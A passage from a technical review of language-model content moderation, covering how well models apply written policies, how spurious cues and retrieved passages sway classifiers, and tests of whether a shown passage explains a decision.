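| OpenAI's internal policy reader | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

An accuracy of 46.3% across all policies together can mean a much higher accuracy on each one. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, it would correspond to about 86% on each. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

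The special training raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points when several policies applied, but by only 2.5 and 2.6 points on the public sets. A model can do well on the public sets with ordinary ideas about toxic content. Applying several policies with different boundaries presumably requires closer reading, so training in policy reading should help more there. The gain may also be larger because the internal test resembles the training data more. OpenAI did not reverse a policy in any of these tests to see whether the labels changed.

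OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy, and that this reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything. It uses small, fast classifiers to select which content its internal policy reader examines. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given, so developers can't treat it as a record of how the models applied the policy.

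### Policies that oppose the model's own decisions

*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, September 2026), a study from eBay, tested opposing policies directly on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The study used open-weight models because the provider of a closed model may add hidden instructions, which would make it unclear what the developer's policy was conflicting with.

They first asked each model to answer REMOVE or ALLOW without any policy. The items were 500 health claims, which fact-checkers had rated true, false, mixed or unproven, and 500 tweets, which annotators had classed as hate speech, offensive or neither. The models' answers served as a baseline. Barreto and colleagues then wrote two policies for each topic:

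- The looser policy allows unproven health claims and removes only those that contradict scientific consensus. For tweets, it removes only explicit dehumanisation based on characteristics such as race or religion.
- The stricter policy removes any health claim without clear mainstream support and any tweet that someone could find offensive. Both versions add, "When in doubt, remove."

A looser policy can only change items that the model had removed, and a stricter policy only those it had allowed. Barreto and colleagues call these items the divergence zone, D. The override success rate is the share of them on which the decision changed:

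OSR = (number of items in D whose decision changed) / (number of items in D)

They call the rest "alignment inertia". For example, Llama had removed 157 health claims and allowed 343. Under the looser policy, it allowed 109 of the 157, an OSR of 69.4%, and under the stricter policy, it removed 35 of the 343, or 10.2%.

| Topic | Model | Looser policy: items in D | OSR | Stricter policy: items in D | OSR |
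|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims | Llama | 157 | 69.4% | 343 | 10.2% |
| | Mistral | 310 | 80.0% | 190 | 67.4% |
| Tweets | Llama | 373 | 50.9% | 127 | 48.0% |
| | Mistral | 414 | 73.4% | 86 | 58.1% |

On both topics, both models were easier to make more permissive than more restrictive. Barreto and colleagues conclude that even when a platform writes a clear policy and puts it in the right place, the model can still fail to apply it to a predictable part of the platform's content.

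When a model kept its old decision, they also recorded the probability of the first word of its answer. They describe this confidence as consistently high, at 61% to 95%, but their table also lists 41% for Mistral under the looser health policy.

### Decisions that should not have changed

The OSR counts every unchanged decision in the divergence zone as a failure, but many of those decisions were right under the new policy. According to the study's key, the stricter policy still allows tweets in the class "neither" and health claims rated true, and the looser policy still removes hate speech and false claims. A model that had removed a hateful tweet and still removed it under the looser policy followed that policy, but the OSR counts its decision as resistance.

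The published percentages for each class are enough to calculate the underlying counts (for health claims, the match is within rounding error). The counts make it possible to separate the decisions that should have changed from those that should not have.

| Topic | Model | Looser: should change, did | Looser: should stay, changed | Stricter: should change, did | Stricter: should stay, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
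| Health claims | Llama | 56 of 70 (80%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 22 of 130 (17%) | 13 of 213 (6%) |
| | Mistral | 174 of 194 (90%) | 74 of 116 (64%) | 54 of 73 (74%) | 74 of 117 (63%) |
| Tweets | Llama | 156 of 227 (69%) | 34 of 146 (23%) | 24 of 28 (86%) | 37 of 99 (37%) |
| | Mistral | 222 of 265 (84%) | 82 of 149 (55%) | 13 of 14 (93%) | 37 of 72 (51%) |

When the decision should have changed, the policies worked better than the OSR suggests. For tweets, the asymmetry reverses, with Llama adopting the stricter policy in 86% of real conflicts and the looser one in 69%. However, the figures for the stricter policy are based on only 28 and 14 tweets.

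The other columns show a different problem, which the OSR counts as success. Under the stricter health policy, Mistral changed 74% of the decisions it should have changed and 63% of those it should not have. It became stricter overall, largely regardless of which claims the policy covered. In all eight pairs, decisions that should have changed did so more often than the others, so the content of the policies had some effect. But much of the change was a general shift toward removing or allowing.

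Llama still responds poorly to the stricter health policy, with 22 of 130. It may be resisting the policy, but it may also lack the facts to apply it, because the policy requires the model to remove unsupported claims without identifying them. If Llama wrongly judged a claim to be well supported, it could apply the policy correctly and still allow the claim. This problem is less likely with tweets, where the offensive words are usually in the text. Adding the fact-checkers' findings to the prompt would show whether Llama was resisting the policy or lacked the facts.

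Barreto and colleagues did not rerun the baseline or try a neutral rewording of it, so some changes may come from the new prompt itself. The baseline prompt they print for both topics asks about a "health claim". If they used it unchanged for the tweets, the models made their baseline decisions on hate speech in response to a question about health claims.

### Fine-tuning toward the new policy

Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on examples labeled according to the new policy. They planned to use 1,500 examples for each policy, but three of the four health conditions had only 515 to 527 because the data ran out. The OSR fell in six of the eight conditions and rose in two. They conclude that fine-tuning can increase a model's resistance to a policy, and they call it paradoxical that Llama's OSR under the stricter tweet policy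 fell from 48.0% to 21.3%.

Most of the paradox disappears once one asks what a model would score by following the policy's labels exactly. In the stricter tweet condition, only 28 of Llama's 127 decisions should change, so the ideal OSR is 22.0%. The same calculation for all eight conditions gives:

| Policy | Model | OSR with prompt | OSR after fine-tuning | OSR of an exact follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
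| Health, looser | Llama | 69.4% | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| | Mistral | 80.0% | 59.0% | 62.6% |
| Health, stricter | Llama | 10.2% | 45.2% | 37.9% |
| | Mistral | 67.4% | 49.5% | 38.4% |
| Tweets, looser | Llama | 50.9% | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| | Mistral | 73.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Tweets, stricter | Llama | 48.0% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| | Mistral | 58.1% | 11.6% | 16.3% |

Fine-tuning moved the rate closer to the ideal in every condition. A model could reach the ideal rate by changing the wrong decisions, but the study gives enough detail to check this for Llama under the stricter tweet policy. With the prompt alone, 86 of the 127 decisions agreed with the policy's labels, compared with 116 after fine-tuning. Llama had learned not to flag inoffensive tweets, as its training labels required.

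The health results are worse, and the shortage of data probably did matter there. Barreto and colleagues mention that the examples for the looser health policy were mostly labeled REMOVE, the opposite of what the model needed to learn. After fine-tuning, Llama changed 33.1% of its decisions under that policy, well below the ideal of 44.6%.

The study also used TRAK, a method that estimates how strongly each training example influenced a given answer. The new examples generally influenced unchanged decisions less than changed ones. Barreto and colleagues measured this difference as the probability that a randomly picked changed decision has a higher influence score than a randomly picked unchanged one. The probability was at least 0.85 in six of the eight conditions, according to their table (the text gives seven). They see the scores as a way to locate where the model resists change. Since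 many unchanged decisions were correct, a low score may just as well mark items about which the model had little to learn.

### Larger and newer models

Platforms that do their own fine-tuning often choose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but results on these models may not carry over to much larger ones. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark meant for this kind of question, pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies containing 61,699 distinct rules. One of its three levels uses novel policies, so that a model can't succeed by relying on the ideas about safety it learned in training.

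Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested current models on a real platform's policy, though not on opposing ones. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave the models either short label definitions alone or those definitions with the policy's underlying principles, its detailed rules, or both. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which 2.7% were harmful, the F1 scores with the full policy (3,014 words and 177 rules) were 0.60 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.52 for both Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 (open models with 31 and 27 billion parameters), and 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22. Because the sample had only about 27 harmful posts, a few decisions can change these scores noticeably.

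More detail in the policy made the models flag fewer posts and brought them closer to the human labels. The extra rules changed about 5% of Gemma's decisions, or about 50 posts, which is a lot given that Gemma flagged only about 43 posts with the full policy. Majumdar and colleagues see a sign of stability in the 95% of Gemma's decisions and 96% of Qwen's that stayed the same at every level of detail, but nearly all the posts are harmless, so these percentages can be high even when many of the flags change.

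The study also includes two models trained specifically for safety. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was trained on a fixed list of harms. Replacing that list with Bluesky's policy cut its false-alarm rate on posts from verified organisations from 15.3% to 4.5%, so the new policy did affect its decisions. But its F1 on the random posts rose only from 0.14 to 0.24, while Llama 4, the general model it was built from, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, which was trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13. Its small size, 3 billion parameters, may partly explain these results. Still, training a model to use policies doesn't guarantee that it will use them well, even though such training helped OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own tests.

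### Quoting the policy

For 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to justify their decisions by copying the relevant lines of the policy word for word. Gemma never quoted 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen never quoted 47.5%. The share of rules that neither model quoted was 40.1%, compared with 36.7% for Gemini and GPT-5.6.

The models didn't necessarily overlook those rules, since many of the policy's rules had few or no posts to apply to. The sample covered nine kinds of harm, such as nudity, threats and rudeness, while the policy also deals with copyright, impersonation and the sale of weapons.

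Gemma and Qwen quoted similar rules when they chose the same label. The rank correlation between how often each model quoted each rule was 0.82 in those cases and 0.58 when their labels differed. For posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, Gemma tended to quote the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the note that allows crude language when it isn't an attack on someone. Both quotations are accurate but support different decisions. Two of the researchers compared the models' quotations in such disagreements, and their agreement about which model supported its label better with the policy was only fair (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

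The models produced these quotations in a separate turn, after they had given their decision. A model that decided from its general sense of what is rude could have looked up a fitting line afterwards, so we can't tell from a quotation which rule led to the decision. We can't tell from the correlations either, because each label has its own definition in the policy, and two models that defend different labels will quote different lines however they reached those labels.

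## Misleading cues that knowledge removes or adds

Suppose that most of the unfair clauses in a training set contain the word "hereby" and few of the fair ones do. A classifier can then score well by relying on "hereby", but it will fail on contracts from lawyers who use the word differently. A knowledge passage might reduce this problem by giving the classifier a better reason to flag a clause, for instance that customers lose their files when a service is terminated suddenly. The same passage might also add spurious cues, such as its tone or length.

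An ordinary accuracy comparison can't separate these effects, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cues.

### Planting a cue

Experimenters can plant a cue in the training data and then test the classifier on inputs where that cue is misleading. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in just 0.3% of the training reviews. At test time, they replaced the original actor's name with the one linked to the opposite sentiment. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative ones.

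A cue can be a writing style as well as a single word. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) made different features correlate with the labels of short texts expressing emotions, then reversed the correlation in a second test set. With the word "honestly" as the cue, BERT's accuracy was 91.4% on the normal test and 20.3% on the reversed one. With formal or casual style as the cue, it was 89.1% and 30.2%. They found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

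Neither experiment adds knowledge. To test whether knowledge helps, an experimenter would train classifiers on the same cue-laden clauses with and without passages. In this invented example, "hereby" occurs in all the unfair training clauses and in none of the fair ones:

| Classifier | Accuracy, cue as in training | Accuracy, cue reversed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
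| Random passages | 89% | 57% | 32 points |
| Selected passages | 88% | 70% | 18 points |

With two labels, the fall has a simple meaning. Suppose that the cue decides a share w of the clauses and that the classifier judges the rest on their merits, with accuracy a. Then:

accuracy with the cue as in training = w + (1 − w) × a

accuracy with the cue reversed = (1 − w) × a

The difference is w. In the example, the classifier decides 40% of the clauses by the word "hereby" without a passage and 18% with a selected one. Of this 22-point improvement, 8 points come from having any passage and 14 from having a relevant one. But the classifier with selected passages does worst on the normal test, so a developer who ran only that test would discard the passages.

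The second hypothesis needs a different check, in which the classifier receives the passage without the clause. If it still predicts the labels better than guessing from their frequencies would, the passages themselves contain a signal, which could be a spurious cue or a leaked verdict.

### Evidence that did not displace the cues

An early result from fact-checking counts against the first hypothesis. In the dataset FEVER, a classifier receives a claim with sentences from Wikipedia and decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or do neither. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT labelled 61.7% of the claims correctly without any evidence, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Annotators had made many of the false claims by negating true ones, and claims containing phrases such as "did not" had the label "refuted"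 83% of the time.

Schuster and colleagues then built claim-evidence pairs in which such phrases don't help predict the label. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim about a contrary fact, with its own evidence. For example, they matched "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its evidence with a claim that he is American and evidence supporting it. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted, so every phrase occurs equally often with each label.

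BERT trained on claims with evidence classified 86.2% of the ordinary supported and refuted pairs correctly, but only 58.3% of the newly written ones, where guessing gives 50%. Although the input contained the text that settled each claim, the classifier still relied heavily on the claim's wording. Giving more weight to training examples whose wording pointed to the wrong label raised accuracy on the new pairs to 61.6%. This is a hard case for added knowledge to correct, because training had rewarded the use of wording cues. But most fine-tuned encoders learn from data with some such cues, and adding a passage doesn't remove the reward for using them.

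### Stereotypes paired with hateful posts

*Incorporating Human Explanations for Robust Hate Speech Detection* (Chen, Ladhak et al., 2024) reports a more encouraging result. The study used Social Bias Frames, a collection of about 60,000 posts in which annotators wrote out the stereotype that each hateful post implies. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier that read only the post detected hate speech with 80.9% accuracy. A second RoBERTa model reached 87.6%. It read the post together with a stereotype and decided whether the stereotype was present in the post, unrelated to it or the opposite of what it implied.

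They then attacked both models. One attack deleted the word with the most influence on the decision. The others inserted words that the model associated with another label but that shouldn't change the meaning. The losses of accuracy, in points, were:

| Attack | Hate speech model | Stereotype model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the most influential word | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Insert common words | 14.1 | 10.6 |
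| Insert rare or misspelled words | 38.4 | 11.3 |
| Start the post with a question word | 19.2 | 2.6 |

The stereotype was part of the input, so it is background knowledge in the full sense. But the two models perform different tasks, so comparing them is not the same as comparing f(x) with f(x, k). The second model can't replace the first unless someone chooses a stereotype to pair with each new post.

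The way Chen and colleagues built the second task could also explain much of the robustness. They made the "opposite" examples by taking hateful posts and replacing one word of the stereotype with an antonym. Hateful posts therefore occur under both "present" and "opposite", so no word in the post distinguishes these two labels. This resembles the balancing that Schuster and colleagues did by hand, and it would weaken word cues even if the model learned nothing about hate from the stereotypes.

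The same method may have added a misleading cue to the stereotypes. A stereotype with one word swapped for its antonym often reads oddly, and a model could learn to label odd sentences "opposite" without using the post. Running the model on the stereotypes alone would have tested this. The attacks changed only the posts, so they couldn't reveal it.

### Explanations that the model writes

In a related method, the model writes the added text itself. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, used human-written explanations to fine-tune GPT-3 to write an explanation before its label. At test time, the model received only the item. Because the human explanations were training targets and never inputs, the results don't directly concern knowledge passages.

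Ludan and colleagues ran what is still the most thorough planted-cue test of explanatory text. For each task, they selected 1,000 training examples so that every example with one label contained a cue and no example with the other label did. The cues included sentence length, the tense of the first verb and whether the first noun was plural. The test sets had the natural mix of examples, in which the cue is nearly useless for predicting the label. The four tasks were choosing the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE), checking facts (CREAK), judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) and detecting offensive posts (SBIC). The table gives the average accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model.

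| Task | Labels only: no cue / cue | Fall | With explanations: no cue / cue | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 / 91.9 | 5.1 | 95.6 / 91.7 | 3.9 |
| CREAK | 84.2 / 69.1 | 15.1 | 85.0 / 79.1 | 6.0 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 / 71.4 | 20.3 | 89.2 / 84.4 | 4.9 |
| SBIC | 79.0 / 67.9 | 11.2 | 75.0 / 70.4 | 4.7 |

The cue is useless in these test sets rather than reversed, so a decision that follows it is right about half the time. Accuracy therefore falls by w × (a − 0.5), where w is the share of decisions that follow the cue and a is the accuracy without the cue. For e-SNLI, w is about 0.49 for the model trained on labels only and 0.13 for the one that writes explanations. Ludan and colleagues measured similar correlations between the cue and the models' answers, 0.49 and 0.18.

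The protection was uneven. On offensive posts, a sentence-length cue reduced the accuracy of the labels-only model to 50.4%, and explanations raised it only to 53.4%, still close to guessing. When there was no cue, explanations lowered accuracy by an average of 1.75 points in the largest GPT-3 model and 13.2 points in the smallest. In a test on e-SNLI with weaker cues, explanations helped only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8.

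To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example the explanation of another example with the same label. On CREAK and e-SNLI, matching explanations raised accuracy by 10.25 points over training on labels only, while shuffled explanations raised it by 2.85. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the explanations being relevant to their examples. The smaller figure is less certain because, for one of the conditions without explanations (e-SNLI with verb tense as the cue), the paper gives an accuracy of 76.0% in one table and 85.8% in another, a difference much larger than the 2.85-point gain.

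Cues still had plenty of influence on the model's answers when explanations were shuffled. On CREAK, shuffled explanations gave the lowest average correlation between cue and answer, 0.12 against 0.25 with matching explanations. But this average combines two positive values (0.46 and 0.32) with a negative one (−0.43), where the model had learned to answer against the cue. Ignoring the signs, the average is 0.40.

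A larger training set can undo the benefit of writing explanations. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Writing explanations tended to make the models more robust when examples were few and less robust when they were many, although results varied with the model and task. Their models wrote the explanation after the label, while those of Ludan and colleagues wrote it first, which may account for some of the difference between the two studies' results. All these models are now several generations old.

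### Search results that reveal the label

The second hypothesis also has an early example in fact-checking. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, checked political claims from the websites PolitiFact and Snopes. For each claim, they retrieved the ten top Google results, leaving out the page from which the claim came, and trained classifiers on the claim, on the short texts of the search results, or on both. BERT's macro-F1 scores were:

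| Input | PolitiFact | Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| Search results only | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Both | 0.292 | 0.313 |

The classifier did best when it was given the search results without the claim. The differences were tiny on Snopes, but on PolitiFact adding the claim lowered the score by almost seven points. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the search results by themselves contain a signal. They point out that the same results could come up for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", and a classifier that ignores the claim would have to give both the same label.

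The signal may be partly genuine, because the results may still include other fact-checkers' verdicts, which would be good evidence. But a follow-up with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), concluded that the models rely on features typical of evidence about fake news. Inserting invented statements into truthful evidence hardly changed the models' output. A classifier that compared the evidence with the claim should have responded to some of these statements.

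Even the form of a passage can affect an answer. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered retrieved Wikipedia texts without changing their meaning. They simplified the language, had a model paraphrase the text, reordered the sentences, changed the format, or added a date or web address. Some changes led two language models to give wrong answers where they had been right, and some corrected more answers than they made wrong. The results show that such cues exist, but the task was question answering, so how often they change a classifier's label is unknown.

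### Passages that take sides

In stance detection, a passage about a politician may itself be for or against that politician, which gives the classifier a cue that is hard to avoid. Nguyen and Kim tested this with eight zero-shot models from 2024: two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The tweets came from three datasets with 12 targets in all: COVID-19-Stance (four pandemic topics), P-Stance (three American politicians) and SemEval 2016 (five subjects, such as atheism and abortion).

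Every tweet about a target came with the same passage, of one of four kinds:

- the target's Wikipedia text
- a summary that GPT-4o mini wrote from a web search
- the Wikipedia text, rewritten by GPT-4o mini to oppose the target
- the Wikipedia text, rewritten to favour the target

The request for the slanted versions told GPT-4o mini to be discreet and leave the facts unchanged. Averaging the published results over the eight models gives these changes in accuracy, in points, compared with no passage:

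| Dataset | Wikipedia | Web | Wikipedia, against | Wikipedia, in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19-Stance | −5.7 | −8.5 | −9.3 | −5.9 |
| P-Stance | −5.3 | −5.2 | −9.1 | −5.2 |
| SemEval 2016 | −2.3 | −1.4 | −6.1 | −5.0 |

Accuracy fell in 91 of the 96 combinations of model, dataset and passage. The largest losses of macro-F1 were 15.7 points with plain Wikipedia text (the smallest Llama on P-Stance), 18.3 with web text (Claude 3 Haiku on COVID-19-Stance) and 27.9 with slanted text (the smallest Llama on SemEval, given the hostile version). Larger models tended to lose less. Plain Wikipedia text lowered accuracy across the three datasets by an average of 6.1 points for the smallest Qwen model and 1.6 for the largest.

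For comparison, Nguyen and Kim trained He and colleagues' BERT classifier, whose gains from Wikipedia text first suggested that such text was useful. Its accuracy changed by −1.4 to +1.0 points.

### Why macro-F1 sometimes rose

Macro-F1 rose in 15 of the 96 combinations, all of them on P-Stance, but accuracy fell in all 15. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 12.1 macro-F1 points from Wikipedia, and the largest Qwen gained 15.9 from the hostile version. The other 13 gains were between 1.3 and 11.5 points.

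These rises are probably an artefact of scoring. P-Stance has only two labels, "favour" and "against", in roughly equal numbers. Without a passage, GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 80.9%, so its macro-F1 should be close to 80. The reported figure is 53.8, almost exactly two-thirds of 80.9. This would happen if the scoring program treated an invalid answer, such as "neutral", as a third label with an F1 of zero. A single invalid answer for a target would then cut that target's macro-F1 by a third.

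The largest Qwen model also fits this explanation. With the hostile passage, its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.9%, but its macro-F1 rose from 65.2 to 81.1, nearly level with accuracy. The passage seems to have stopped the model from answering "neutral" without making it better at recognising stance. Some of the large macro-F1 losses on P-Stance may be artefacts of the opposite change, with models starting to answer "neutral", so accuracy is the safer measure there.

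### Adopting the passage's stance

Nguyen and Kim's explanation for the losses is that the models adopt the stance of the passage. To test it, they first asked each model for the stance of the passage itself. Call the answer s. The net adoption rate compares how often the model gives that label to tweets:

net adoption rate = (share of tweets labelled s with the passage) − (share labelled s without it)

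The harmful adoption rate looks only at tweets that switched to s:

harmful adoption rate = (share of tweets that switched to s wrongly) − (share that switched to s correctly)

Suppose a model labels the passage "against" the target. Without the passage, it labels 40 of 100 tweets "against". With the passage, it adds this label to 15 tweets and removes it from 3, for a total of 52, so the net adoption rate is +12 points. If 10 of the 15 added labels are wrong and 5 are right, the harmful adoption rate is +5 points.

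They calculated these rates for four of the models on the three datasets. The average net adoption rate was above zero in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in 10 when they used the passage's sentiment (positive or negative) instead of its stance. The average harmful adoption rate was above zero for all models and datasets.

The harmful adoption rate is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. A fairly accurate model already labels most of the truly "against" tweets correctly, so few of the remaining tweets are "against". Anything that makes the model switch more tweets to "against" will therefore cause mostly wrong switches, whether or not the passage's stance is the cause.

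The two slanted versions are better evidence because they are supposed to contain the same facts. On P-Stance, Claude 3 Haiku lost 18.0 points of accuracy with the hostile version and 2.4 with the favourable one. The flip rate is at least as large as the difference in accuracy, so at least 15.6% of the model's labels must have differed between the two versions. If the rewriting did leave the facts unchanged, the slant had a large effect on this model. For the largest Qwen, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 2.1%.

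Yeste and Rosso's retrieved passages similarly shifted labels toward the values that the passages described. This risk is probably greatest when the passage itself could receive one of the labels. For example, a biography of a politician can be "favourable", and a note on supremacist slogans can be "hateful". The risk is probably lower for a rule for telling two products apart, because the rule itself could not receive either product's label.

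Nguyen and Kim did not run a control with irrelevant text, so we don't know how much of the loss would occur with any passage. Their prompt also introduced the passage with "The following information can be helpful", which encourages the model to use it.

### Step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning

Four of the models were prompted to reason step by step, to integrate the information and not to adopt its stance automatically, but passages still lowered performance in most cases. The largest average loss of macro-F1 was 16.7 points without worked examples in the prompt (Claude 3 Haiku) and 9.5 points with them (GPT-4o mini), both on COVID-19-Stance.

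Fine-tuning helped more. Nguyen and Kim trained small sets of added weights, in two sizes, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. For each size, they compared performance with and without a passage in 48 combinations of model, target and passage:

| | Before training | After training, smaller set | After training, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in accuracy | −3.28 | −0.07 | −0.41 |
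| Average change in macro-F1 | −2.21 | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Combinations with lower accuracy | 32 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 25 of 48 |

They conclude that training reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. But if the passages had no effect after training, about half of the combinations would still show a loss by chance, and the remaining averages are small compared with the variation between combinations. The trained models seem to have learned to ignore the passages, which removes any benefit as well as most of the harm.

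Biased material doesn't always affect the label so strongly. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), slanted prompts for Llama 3.1 changed about half of the documents that a fact-checking system retrieved, but shifted its verdicts by only 0 to 4%. More verdicts could have changed than this suggests, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The model also refused to write supporting text for some harmful claims but readily wrote text refuting them, so the collected evidence may lean toward "false" before any classifier receives it.

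### Finding cues that nobody planted

A planted cue tests only for a weakness that the experimenter thought of. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) used cues already in the data. In SNLI, the dataset e-SNLI is based on, 2,368 training examples with the word "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. For many such words, the paper compared a model's accuracy on test items that had the word's usual label with its accuracy on items that had a different one. A large gap indicates that the model uses the words. Rebalancing the training data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

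Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search and then test whether the classifier really uses each cue. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One pattern is true when the second sentence contains a word such as "never" or "not".
2. A statistical filter runs the code on 5,000 labelled items and keeps patterns that go with a label in two separate halves of the data.
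3. A screening step looks at items that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the pattern's usual label there more often than on items without the pattern, the pattern stays in.
4. GPT-4o edits items to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The effect of a cue is the average change in the probability of its usual label y:

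Δp = average of [p(y | edited item) − p(y | original item)]

On MNLI, a dataset for the same task as SNLI, the first step proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates, faulty code and weak associations left ten. Edits to the sentence pairs confirmed that BERT uses nine of the ten as cues and RoBERTa uses six. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited pairs so that the two sentences no longer shared more than two words, the probability of "entailment" fell by about 15 points.

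The tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had the strongest association with its label, yet the system did not confirm it for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this to suggest that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data. The evidence is weak, because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as removing some confirmed cues did. With only 27 usable edits, the test had little chance of confirming an effect of that size.

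On film reviews, the system confirmed none of the 13 testable patterns, which were made up of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". An edit must preserve the review's sentiment, so it presumably replaces "terrible" with another negative expression, which is unlikely to change the classifier's answer. On toxic comments, the system confirmed all ten patterns. The strongest was insults such as "idiot", which are arguably a good reason to call a comment toxic. The edits show that a classifier uses a pattern, but deciding whether the pattern is spurious still takes judgement.

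The system also misses patterns that don't fit into a line of code, such as topic or subtle style. When several cues occur together, GPT-4o removes them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of each one.

### The missing direct test

Few studies, if any, have planted a cue and compared the same classifier with and without a knowledge passage. Work on spurious cues from 2025 and 2026 mostly leaves knowledge out. Eshuijs and colleagues locate the cue inside the model and switch off the parts that respond to it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) replaces a known cue with its possible variants and combines the model's predictions for all of them. Studies of retrieved text change the passage but rarely plant a cue in the item being classified.

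UNMASK could fill this gap with little change, since it already handles inputs made of two texts, but Ravuru and Srivastava have not run it on classifiers with added knowledge. An experimenter would find the cues in the items and measure Δp for each one in three versions of the classifier, with no passage, random passages and selected passages. If "hereby" had a Δp of −15 points without a passage, −13 with random ones and −5 with selected ones, relevant knowledge would have removed most of the cue's effect.

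The passage has to stay the same when the item is edited. Otherwise, removing "hereby" could make the program retrieve a different passage, and Δp would mix the effects of the word and the new text. A second run with fresh retrieval would show the combined effect, which users of the finished system experience.

The same search could then cover cues in the passages. Possible cues are that a passage is missing, has more than sixty words, contains a word like "extremist", or shares many words with the item. The experimenter would edit the passage but not the item. If a passage takes sides, an edit could remove the slant and keep the facts, which would separate slant from facts more carefully than Nguyen and Kim's rewritten versions did.

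## Tests of whether the passage shown explains the decision

When a website prints a legal reason beside a flagged clause, most readers will assume that the reason led to the flag. Experimenters can check this by changing the passage and running the classifier again on the same clause. A passage that explains a decision should pass three tests:

- Necessity: without the passage, the label changes.
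- Sufficiency: the passage is enough to produce the label when the classifier gets no other passage.
- Direction: when someone edits the passage's content, the label moves the way the new content implies.

When the classifier receives a single passage, tests of necessity and sufficiency both compare its output without the passage, f(x), with its output given the passage, f(x, k). The two tests differ only when it receives several passages. A sufficiency test also needs a baseline, because if the classifier already labels the clause unfair without any passage, even an irrelevant passage will seem sufficient.

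For a whole set of items, causal theory has a probability for each, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

probability of necessity = share of items called "unfair" with the passage that would be "fair" without it

probability of sufficiency = share of items called "fair" without the passage that would be "unfair" with it

In medicine or economics, nobody can observe the same case both with and without an intervention, so the data often give only a range for these probabilities, as *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains. A classifier can run on the same clause with and without the passage, so experimenters can count how often its decision changes. The invented classifier R called six clauses unfair with the passage and two of those six fair without it, so its probability of necessity is one third. Its probability of sufficiency is also one third.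 Random text would give the same two figures, which is why the directional test is needed.

The experiments with swapped label definitions were directional tests, and GPT-4 mostly failed them on a familiar task. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies the same idea to written explanations. The evaluators work out what an explanation implies for edited cases, then run the model on those cases to check. An explanation that describes a few simple behaviours may face easier cases than one that describes a broad policy. A passage as vague as "such terms may harm consumers" implies so little about edited cases that it can hardly fail the test.

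### Two passages with the same content

Suppose the termination clause comes with passages A, "The provider may end the contract for any reason", and B, "The provider needs no grounds to end the contract". In another run it comes with C, "Ending a service without notice is unfair if customers store files there", and D, "Box stores its customers' files". The invented probabilities of "unfair" are:

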